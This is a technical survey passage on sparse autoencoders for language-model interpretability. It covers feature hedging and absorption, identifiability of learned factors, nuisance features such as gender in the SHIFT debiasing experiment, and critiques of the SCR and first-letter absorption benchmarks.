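Because a language model's true factors are unknown, Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. If an existing feature has taken on part of a missing factor, it should lose that part once the factor has its own feature. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 additional features, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. The hedging degree is how much the original features' decoder directions differ between the two versions, measured along the new features'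 directions, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions. They compared decoders because absorption changes the parent feature's encoder but not its decoder direction.

Among SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 features, the hedging degree was by far the highest in those with 4,096 features or fewer. It fell as the SAEs grew but stayed above zero in the largest. BatchTopK SAEs had more hedging than SAEs with an L1 penalty, which fits the toy-model result that an L1 penalty can suppress mixing between positively correlated factors.

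The trend with width is stronger evidence than the amount remaining at 65,536 features. Random directions are probably too lenient a baseline. New features lie in the part of the space where activations vary, and ordinary training noise may also move decoder directions mostly within that part.

In a more concrete example, the researchers added one feature to an SAE of 8,192, and the new feature came to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing feature that lost the most along the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. Stylesheets are one of several things that "rel" can link, so the "rel" feature and the stylesheet feature are close to a parent and child.

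Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested larger dictionaries on artificial data with 16,384 known factors in 768 dimensions. The data included correlations and hierarchies, and the SAEs had only 4,096 features. Strengthening the correlations increased the share of variance that the SAEs explained but slightly lowered the features' F1 scores as detectors of the factors. Hedging would produce this combination, because correlated factors are easier to reconstruct together and harder to tell apart. The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent factors. The whole gap can't be attributed to hedging, because the data also contained hierarchies that allow absorption.

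### Hedging compared with absorption

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure towards sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Features available | One for each factor | None for one of the factors |
| Encoder of the parent's feature | Turns off or weakens when the child is present | Responds to the child as well |
| Decoder | The child's feature also writes the parent; the parent's feature is correct | The parent's feature also writes part of the child |
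| Wider dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |
| Stronger L1 penalty | More absorption of correlated factors | Less hedging under positive correlation, no help otherwise |

Shrinking a dictionary to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off because their inner portions are narrow dictionaries.

Hedging makes a detector's value depend on a second factor, and editing the feature changes that factor too. Absorption, by contrast, makes a detector miss cases of its concept.

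### Too few or too many active features

The earlier five-factor experiment showed that features also mix positively correlated factors when too few features are allowed to fire at once. If an input contains three factors but only two features can be active, one factor goes unrepresented, just as if it had no feature. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the features took on negative components of the other factors instead. In their example, "Harry Potter" and "French poetry" rarely occur together, so a feature for French poetry might subtract some of the Harry Potter direction.

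In a larger test, the data had 50 correlated factors, with an average of 11 active per input. An SAE with an average of 11 active features learned the true factors. With 5 active features, every feature was a mixture of factors. With 18, many features were still correct, but others were mixtures.

When the budget of active features is too small, mixing factors lowers the loss. With 5 active features, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true factors, limited to the same 5, had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the budget is below the true number of active factors, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training will not settle on it, wherever it starts. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active features and preferring the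 lower curve. At small budgets, this would lead them to reject a correct dictionary.

Allowing too many active features seems less harmful than allowing too few. An SAE that started with 20 active features and gradually moved to 11 still learned the correct features, while one that started with 2 and moved up to 11 kept many incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that training with too few active features rewards mixtures, while training with too many only fails to rule them out.

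For language models, where the right number of active features is unknown, they propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Features that share pieces of the same factors point in more similar directions, and in the toy data this average was lowest at the true number. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply when the number of active features fell below about 200. The best results on more than 100 probing tasks also came at around 200. Many publicly available SAEs activate fewer than 100 features.

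The figure of 200 is approximate. For one Gemma layer, the measure was nearly flat over a wide range of budgets, so it is more useful for ruling out budgets that are clearly too small than for finding the best one. There may also be no single best budget. At 750 active features, some features appeared purer than at 200 and others more mixed, which suggests that the budget was too low for some and too high for others.

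### Composite features

If two factors occur together often enough, an SAE may learn a feature for the combination. Chanin and colleagues cite an example by Demian Till, in which an SAE has a feature for "red triangle" as well as features for "red" and "triangle". The combined feature takes up a place in the dictionary, but it lets the SAE represent a red triangle with one active feature instead of two.

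Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that composites lengthen the description of factors that occur alone. They imagine a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree by itself, this person needs another word meaning "no sidewalk". The vocabulary is then no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and a lone tree takes two words to describe instead of one. They use similar reasoning to prove that a dictionary too small to hold every factor still approximately recovers the most common ones, if it may use as many active features as the true factors require and if, for any two factors, each sometimes occurs without the other. They extend the result, with an adjustment, to hierarchies.

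The theorem assumes a limit on how many features any one input may use, whereas L1 and BatchTopK limit the average number per input. If the person rarely sees a tree or a sidewalk alone, "sidewalktree" shortens the average description even though it lengthens a few. The argument against composites is therefore weaker for many of the SAEs people train.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in their 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of data, 26% to 59% of features matched. In three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, the largest or second-largest SAE recovered each level best. Some parent features disappeared in larger SAEs and returned in still larger ones, contrary to the expectation that larger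 SAEs only produce finer features.

These results limit how severe mixing can be, but they don't rule out some hedging. Peng and colleagues count a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with the true one is high enough, and a feature with direction A + 0.24B has a similarity of 0.97 with A. Two SAEs trained on the same data could also learn the same mixtures. The matches between different kinds of data are more convincing, because correlations between factors probably differ between kinds.

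### Factors that exclude each other

Two factors can also be negatively correlated because they are opposite ends of one scale, such as pressure being too high or too low. The network may represent them along a single direction with opposite signs. Ordinary SAE activations cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two features for this direction, one for each sign.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE whose features can fire positively or negatively, so one feature can represent a pair of opposite factors. If a fraction *p* of factors belongs to such pairs, the dictionary needs only 1 − *p*/2 times as many features. They compared a signed SAE with 16,384 features to an ordinary one with 32,768 at three places in each of two language models. With 64 active features on average, the smaller SAE explained nearly as much variance as the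 larger one, or slightly more, in all six comparisons. Its share of features that never fired was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

Having fewer features did not make them cleaner, however. In a blinded audit, the researchers rarely found an opposition that a person could name between a feature's positive and negative sides, even though about three quarters of the features in some SAEs used both signs. Two unrelated factors can share a signed feature if they seldom occur together, so this design may itself mix factors. It did make editing more predictable, because turning one signed feature up or down pushed the model's behaviour in opposite directions. Pairs of ordinary features with opposite directions did not have this effect.

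### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the decomposition

So far, we have assumed that A and B are the true factors, but activations alone do not establish this. In the simplest case, the inputs are A and A + B. One explanation is that A is always present and B is present half the time. Another is that there are two mutually exclusive factors, C = A and D = A + B. Both explanations produce the same activations, so more data cannot distinguish them. Sparsity favours C and D because only one of them is active at a time, and absorption produces this same dictionary.

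Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, state the problem formally. A model *M* consists of a distribution of factors and a rule for combining them into activations, and $P^M$ is the resulting distribution of activations. A class of models is identifiable if, for any two models in it,

$$P^{M} = P^{M'} \;\Longrightarrow\; M \sim M',$$

where ∼ means that they differ only in something trivial, such as the order or scale of the factors. Without restrictions on the class, this fails. It is not enough to assume that factors are sparse and add up linearly, as SAEs do.

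The failure is clearest when two factors always occur together with equal strength. Only the sum of their directions appears in the activations, so any two directions with the same sum fit equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate such factors without additional assumptions. A wider dictionary does not solve this because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it provides more candidate directions but no evidence that the network uses them.

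#### Assumptions that restore identifiability

One set of assumptions comes from dictionary learning, the older field from which SAEs derive. Suppose that at most *s* factors are active on any input and that any 2*s* factor directions are linearly independent. If two different codes with at most *s* active factors each gave the same activation, their difference would be a nonzero combination of at most 2*s* directions that adds up to zero, which linear independence rules out. The activations therefore determine the codes once the directions are known. To determine the directions as well, Squires and Ravikumar assume that every combination of *s* factors occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Correlated factors can satisfy this, but a strict hierarchy cannot, because the child never occurs without its parent. The result also assumes that the total number of factors and *s* are known.

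Peng and colleagues relax the last requirement. Under similar assumptions about the variety of combinations, they prove that no other dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly can have a lower maximum number of active features. They also prove that any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many on some input. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also allows the number of factors to be unknown, but assumes that different factors seldom occur together and have well-separated directions.

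Another approach, independent component analysis, assumes that the factors are independent and that at most one of them is Gaussian. The second condition is necessary because independent Gaussian factors of equal variance look the same after any rotation. The standard version also requires no more factors than dimensions, which excludes superposition. A nuisance factor correlated with a concept violates the independence assumption.

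Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, pursue the more modest goal of getting nearly the same result from two training runs on the same data. They prove that even with a fixed dictionary, the results may differ, because two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different features. Their conditions for near-agreement include a low reconstruction error, features that remain distinguishable when they fire together, and no two features that always occur together.

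Ordinary TopK SAEs trained repeatedly on Pythia-160m agreed only partially. Matched decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active features overlapped by only 40%. Allowing negative activations raised these figures to 0.87 and 63%. A more elaborate encoder gave almost perfect agreement on artificial data but did slightly worse than the ordinary SAE on Pythia. If there is one true set of factors, disagreement shows that at least some runs are wrong. Agreement would not prove that the features are correct, since every run could learn the same hedged features.

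Information beyond the activations can replace some of these assumptions. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, uses labels for a language model's behaviour instead of labels for the concepts. In its example, a model predicts from a short biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. The model usually answers yes for high-income occupations and no for low-income ones, but its answer for medium-income ones depends on gender. This gives four classes of behaviour. For accountants, a medium-income occupation, the model's answers differ only by gender, which helps to separate gender from occupation even if the two are correlated in the data.

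Their proof assumes that behaviour depends log-linearly on the concepts, and that every concept has a pair of behaviour classes where changing that concept alone is necessary and sufficient to move from one class to the other. On artificial data with two linearly mixed factors, the features they recovered had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true factors, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct.

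## Nuisance factors found in trained dictionaries

Activations alone don't determine how to separate correlated factors, so researchers have to check which features encode a nuisance factor in each trained SAE. Some nuisance factors have their own features, which users can ignore or remove, while others share a feature with a concept.

### Position and topic

SAEs often have features that track position in the text. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They ran 5,000 passages through Gemma 2 2B and measured the model's activations along each feature's decoder direction. For some features, this measurement had an absolute rank correlation above 0.4 with the distance from the start of the text, the last newline or the last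 full stop. Inserting extra newlines did not affect the features that track paragraphs, so they seem to follow real paragraph breaks.

A feature with a correlation of 0.4 may also respond to other things. But these frequent features are not just a by-product of SAE training, because hardly any appeared when the researchers removed the features' directions from one layer's activations and trained a new SAE. Position is a nuisance only to someone looking for something else, since a language model needs to know its position to predict, for example, when a sentence will end.

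*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) describes an SAE for a model whose inputs are molecules written as strings of characters. Some of the SAE's features depend on both token type and position. One fires strongly on certain carbon tokens late in the string and more weakly on earlier ones. Another fires mainly on early tokens that close a branch of the molecule. Absorption could produce this pattern, but so could a model that represents early and late carbons differently.

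Topic can be harder to identify. Sun and colleagues found pairs of features with opposite directions that stay active over long stretches of text and change meaning from one text to another. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered the model towards one feature or the other and asked a second language model which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the second model was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A label that fits such a feature in one text may therefore be wrong in another.

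### Language, formatting and individual words

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the evaluation of 113 classification tasks that Peng and colleagues review. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single feature from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one.

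Here one feature encodes both the concept and the language. That fits absorption, since features for other languages could be encoding the concept outside English. Direct evidence would be a feature that fires on the French phrase and adds the general "living room" direction to the reconstruction, like the one Chanin and colleagues found for "short" and the letter S. Alternatively, the model itself may represent the English phrase separately, in which case the SAE feature is accurate.

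In another task, a separate feature represented the nuisance factor. Classifiers had to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text using the activations on the last token. One feature reached an AUC of 0.82, although it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. It looked like a detector of AI text because the AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The problem was in the dataset rather than the feature. An ordinary linear probe also relied on punctuation.

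A feature can also appear to represent reasoning when it responds to individual words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that respond more to reasoning than to other text. They then inserted a few of each feature's associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, they used a language model to help find text without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not.

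Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity favours a word that often accompanies reasoning and suppresses the variation in reasoning itself. The word has a stable direction that a single feature can represent, while reasoning varies in many directions from one example to the next. The word may have a clean feature of its own while reasoning has none, which distinguishes this from absorption and hedging.

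### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

The experiments so far identify nuisance features, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can remove them. Its method, SHIFT, is meant for training data in which a nuisance factor predicts the label as accurately as the concept the classifier should learn. This can happen when each class comes from a different source, for example if scans of sick patients come from one hospital and scans of healthy patients from another. Training on those labels then doesn't favor the concept over the nuisance factor.

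They used *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and then followed these steps:

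1. They estimated how much each SAE feature, at many places in the model, affected the classifier's accuracy on the training data. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
2. They looked at the texts that activated each feature most and judged whether it was relevant to profession. They rejected 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features, such as those that promote words associated with women.
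3. They set the rejected features to zero whenever the model ran.
4. They optionally retrained the classifier on the same biased training set, using the edited model's activations.

One comparison removed the same number of random features. Another used a concept bottleneck classifier, whose only inputs are the similarities between the activations and a list of concept vectors. Two others used labels from the balanced set to find and remove the features or neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. An ideal classifier trained on balanced data served as the upper reference point.

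The table gives results in per cent on the balanced set. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. "Gender match" is how often the classifier's answer agreed with the gender stereotype, where 50 means no reliance on gender.

| Classifier | Pythia accuracy | Pythia worst group | Pythia gender match | Gemma accuracy | Gemma worst group | Gemma gender match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
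| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 | 81.9 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 24.4 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 18.0 | 82.3 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 67.7 | 60.1 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 50.1 |
| Neurons chosen with labels | 75.5 | 41.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 5.6 | 84.3 |
| Features chosen with labels | 88.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 80.8 | 56.7 | 53.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 52.4 |
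| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 93.1 | 50.6 |

Retraining was a demanding test because the training set still rewarded any use of gender. The retrained classifiers relied on profession anyway, so the remaining gender information must have been harder to use. Removing neurons worked poorly because the neurons most involved in predicting gender also helped to predict profession, while the SAE features separated gender from profession better.

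Before retraining, Gemma's accuracy was only 76%. Judging by the scores, one of the two groups missing from training, male nurses and female professors, scored about 50% and the other about 99%. This suggests that the edit mainly pushed the classifier towards one profession. Retraining restored its accuracy, so the edit had left most of the information about profession intact. The low accuracy before retraining may therefore not be a sign of contamination, which would mean that some gender features also carried information about profession.

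Gender is an easy nuisance factor in these biographies because words such as "she" and "his" reveal it. An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports an accuracy of 85.6% after removing only the 10 features of the SAE at Pythia's input, where the model has not yet processed the words in context. Removing the other 45 features gave 84%, and much lower accuracy on the worst group. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training texts worked better than either, giving 93.7% for a classifier on an early layer and 86.5% for one on the layer that Marks and colleagues used.

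Deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT can reveal a nuisance factor that nobody suspected. Still, the experiment shows that SAEs can isolate a factor tied to a few words, but provides little evidence that they can isolate factors the model has to infer from context.

### Spurious correlation removal as a benchmark

SHIFT needs people to judge features, so it is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, automated it as a score for spurious correlation removal (SCR). They train a classifier on biased data, as in SHIFT, and a separate probe for the nuisance factor. They then set the *n* features that contribute most to that probe to zero and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data:

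$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}.$$

$A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the desired concept. A score of 1 means removing the features closed the whole gap, and 0 means it did not help. For SHIFT without retraining, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86 for Pythia and about 0.30 for Gemma. The benchmark uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the nuisance factor, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with the reviewer's sentiment as the nuisance factor.

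A good score requires the chosen features to capture nearly all of the nuisance factor and not much of the concept, but a poor score does not show which condition failed. The method adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after the edit, so any part of the nuisance factor that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the activations.

Typical scores are low. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured an average of 0.17 with 10 features removed and 0.35 with 500 for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features. Among the seven designs that Karvonen and colleagues compared on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs scored highest at the usual sparsity levels, but they had no such advantage on Pythia-160M. Among newer methods, *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports much higher scores than the designs it was compared with, and *Aligned Training* (2026) reports an improvement over standard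 training at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. On Gemma, standard training was slightly better with up to about 110 active features, and aligned training was better above that.

Karvonen and colleagues found that, for most designs, the score fell as the dictionary grew. They suggest that splitting or absorption spreads a nuisance factor over more features than the test removes. The trend fits absorption, which tends to increase with width, but they did not trace individual failures to absorbing features. Hedging alone should produce the opposite trend, since it decreases with width.

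Chanin's audit casts doubt on all of these comparisons. He trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known factors and compared them with a perfect dictionary, made of the true directions and activations. With 10 features removed, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the trained SAEs. With 500 removed, dictionaries whose decoder directions matched the true ones more closely tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only a few features to represent the nuisance factor, so removing a fixed larger number also removes features that the classifier needs.

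The score is also noisy. Chanin evaluated the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds and found that, with 10 features removed, the scores of two single runs must differ by at least 0.03 for the difference to be reliable. In two of four SAEs, the score also fell as training progressed. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR. The benchmark is weak evidence for the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs, though that advantage may be real.

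### Classifiers on SAE features when the data change

Kantamneni and colleagues found that, overall, linear probes coped better with changed data than classifiers built on SAE features. They trained both kinds of classifier on the original data for eight of their tasks and tested them on changed versions. Three versions were in another language, three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and two were harder tests of grammar and logic. If SAE features separated concepts from nuisance factors, the classifiers built on them should have coped better than the linear probes.

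To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank the eight most useful features in three tasks by relevance, and removed those that looked spurious. In two tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, but the change in data had lowered it by much more. They conclude that the main problem was features that seemed relevant but did not generalise, like the one for "living room". Removing a feature works best when it represents only a nuisance factor, because removing one that also represents the concept loses the concept too.

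The eight tests changed the language, names or difficulty, but none varied the strength of a known spurious correlation. They therefore do not settle how SAE classifiers would compare with probes on data like the biographies, where a correlation holds in training and disappears in testing. SHIFT does not settle this either, because it uses SAE features to edit the model and then trains a linear classifier on the edited activations.

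*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear probes favour directions along which activations vary a lot. Suppose that a concept and a nuisance factor separate the training examples equally well, but the nuisance factor's values are five times as large. A probe then needs only a fifth of the weight to use the nuisance factor. Since standard training penalises squared weights, the penalty for using it is 25 times smaller.

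The proposed remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. It requires no labels for the nuisance factor. In a simulation, the nuisance factor agreed with the label on 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. Whitening gave nearly perfect test accuracy when there were fewer noise dimensions than training examples, and it still helped when there were more. It also improved results on standard benchmarks for spurious correlations. The experiments did not involve SAEs, but squared reconstruction error also gives more weight to high-variance directions, so SAEs may learn features for the same nuisance factors.

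Whitening cannot solve every problem with linear probes. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) considers tests on new combinations of familiar factors, such as a male nurse when the training data contained only male professors and female nurses. If a model represents more factors than it has dimensions, different combinations can produce the same activation, and a linear rule that worked on the training combinations may fail on new ones. The paper reports that SAEs also fail on these tests.

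SAE features can also lose information without any change in the data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that a linear classifier on the original representation reached an F1 score of about 0.998 on Imagenette, a small collection of photographs. The best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 with TopK and 0.752 with ReLU. The linear classifier had more supervision, so the scores are not directly comparable. The paper also notes that a feature that stays off on unfamiliar images may simply be a poor detector that also misses many familiar examples.

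### Chance correlations among features

A dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that correlate with any given label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used a statistical method called knockoffs to filter these out. For each feature, the method creates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but provides no additional information about the label. A classifier then receives both, and a feature passes only if it gets more weight than its copy by a large enough margin.

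Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active features of a Pythia-70M SAE and the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He kept 129 features, with the expected share of false discoveries limited to 10%. A feature can fail the test because another feature carries the same information, or because there is too little data to detect a weak effect, so the test does not establish his claim that the other 383 are noise or spurious correlations. The 10% limit is approximate because he treated the feature activations as normally distributed, although most SAE features are zero on most inputs.

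Knockoffs also do not remove nuisance factors whose correlation with the label is real. If most French reviews in a dataset are favourable, a feature for French can pass the test because it helps predict sentiment in that dataset. More data of the same kind would make it more likely to pass.

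## Measuring absorption

The "living room" feature that missed French sentences might have been a case of absorption, or the model might represent the English phrase separately. To distinguish absorption from a separate representation, researchers need a concept whose presence they can check on every input, and evidence that the model represents it. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a token, which is where the "short" example comes from.

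### The first-letter task

The test inputs are tokens in the model's vocabulary that contain only English letters, with or without a leading space. A token's spelling determines its correct label, so labeling "short" as starting with S requires no human judgment. Each letter is also the parent in many hierarchies, because any word that starts with it can be a child.

The researchers prompt the model with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word, and record the activations on the new word's token. Gemma 2 2B usually names the first letter correctly regardless of the token's length, although it spells out whole tokens less accurately as they get longer. To test whether the activations contain the first letter, the researchers train a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and test it on the rest.

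In the Gemma Scope SAEs, no set of first-letter features performed as well as the probes. When few features were active per token, the letter features rarely fired on words that began with other letters, but they missed many words that began with their own. They missed fewer in SAEs with more active features, but also fired on more of the wrong words. Absorption would explain the misses, but so would a feature that had learned the letter badly.

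### The original metric

Chanin and colleagues' metric looks for misses that another feature makes up for. For each letter, it has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the letter.
2. Find the letter's main features. Start with the single most useful feature and add another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splits, such as capital L and lowercase l, from counting as absorption.
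3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are off. If there are more than 200, take a random 200.
4. On each of these tokens, estimate how much zeroing each feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter. This preference is the letter's logit (the model's raw score for it as the next token) minus the average logit of the other 25 letters.
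5. Count the token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect leads the runner-up by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens with the letter that the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

The token "short" passes easily. The feature that replaces "starts with S" has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe and an effect above 6, while every other feature's effect is below 0.5. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases and say any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would also work.

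The metric probably underestimates absorption because it misses tokens on which the main feature fires weakly and tokens on which two features share the absorbed direction about equally. It also stops working after layer 17 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so zeroing a feature on the original token has little effect.

### What the original metric found

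Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. These included hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, and smaller sets they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B with an L1 penalty or TopK. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and those with fewer active features. Both trends fit the proof that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, and a wider dictionary has room for more child features that can absorb the parent. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no clear trend across layers.

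Absorption can affect a large share of a concept's tokens. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports it on 35% of the tokens for one letter.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by zeroing the feature for a word's first letter and turning on the feature for another letter. This often worked with the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, but the effect varied widely around the average, with the answer changing completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption could produce this pattern, because zeroing a feature that is already off leaves the original letter in place. The edits worked better in SAEs with 16,000 features than in those with 65,000.

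### The SAEBench metric

Karvonen and colleagues changed the metric so that it works at every layer and includes partial absorption. Instead of zeroing features, they measure how much each one adds along the probe direction. If feature *i* has activation $a_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$ of length one, and *p* is the probe direction, also of length one, its contribution is

$$c_i = a_i\,(d_i \cdot p).$$

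Let *M* be the letter's main features, chosen much as before, and *A* all other features with a positive contribution. A token receives a score above zero only if the probe classifies it correctly and the main features contribute less than the activation *x* contains along the probe direction, $\sum_M c_i < x \cdot p$. Its score is then

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\sum_{A} c_i}{\sum_{A} c_i + \sum_{M} c_i}.$$

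An SAE's score is the mean token score over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, including those that score zero. SAEBench reports one minus this number, so higher is better.

The definition can also require the other features to supply a minimum share of $x \cdot p$, require each to have a minimum cosine similarity with the probe, and limit how many of them count. All three settings are off by default, so any active feature outside *M* that points even slightly along the probe direction counts as absorbing.

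### One token worked through

Take the token "sparrow" with invented numbers. The activation contains 5.0 units along the S probe's direction, and four features are active.

| Feature | Activation | Cosine similarity with the probe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" (main) | 2 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| "Sparrow" | 20 | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| Birds | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Leading space | 10 | −0.03 | −0.3 |

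The main feature contributes 1.2, which is less than 5.0, so the token qualifies. The "sparrow" and bird features contribute 2.8 together, and the formula ignores the negative contribution. The absorption score is 2.8/(2.8 + 1.2) = 0.70. Under the original metric, the same token would not count because the main feature is active.

Now suppose the main feature is off. The SAEBench score rises to 2.8/2.8 = 1. For the original metric, suppose zeroing the "sparrow" feature lowers the model's preference for S by 4.0 and zeroing the bird feature lowers it by 0.3. The "sparrow" feature leads by 3.7, so the token counts as absorbed. If the effects were 2.4 and 1.8 instead, the lead would be only 0.6 and the token would not count, even though both features contribute to the preference for S.

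### Scores of standard SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had the most absorption. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly, while p-annealing gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better than p-annealing SAEs but consistently had more absorption, so better reconstruction does not guarantee less absorption.

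As with the original metric, scores improved with more active features and worsened with width. Width made only a slight difference for Matryoshka SAEs, which had the least absorption. Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million features also did worse at larger widths. The comparison gave quite different results on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents spelling less well.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives numerical scores for ReLU SAEs with 16,384 features on the same Gemma layer. The table shows them converted to absorption scores, where lower is better.

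| Training tokens | Absorption, L1 weight 0.012 | Absorption, L1 weight 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| 25 million | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| 50 million | 0.021 | 0.054 |
| 500 million | 0.053 | 0.058 |

These SAEs had about 900 to 1,400 active features per token, far more than the typical 20 to 200. Since absorption falls as more features become active, typical SAEs probably score worse. The mean also doesn't show how absorption is distributed. A score of 0.05 could mean that the main features miss 5% of the tokens completely, or that other features supply 5% of the direction on every token. Only the first would cause false negatives for someone using the main features as detectors.

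Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had better absorption scores than those trained on 500 million tokens. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, set 25% or 50% of the weights in trained Gemma Scope SAEs to zero. Absorption scores got only slightly worse, although reconstruction deteriorated, especially at 50%.

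### What the metrics can confuse

Under its default settings, the SAEBench metric can give a plain failure to learn the same score as absorption. Suppose the main feature is off on "sparrow" and the "sparrow" feature has no component along the S direction. The bird feature still contributes 0.4 because its direction overlaps slightly with the probe's. The score is 0.4/0.4 = 1, the same as for full absorption, although the SAE's features supply only 8% of the S direction in the activation. Requiring the other features to supply, say, 40% would exclude this token, but it would also exclude some cases of partial absorption. The original metric would not count this token as absorption, because zeroing the bird feature would barely change the model's answer.

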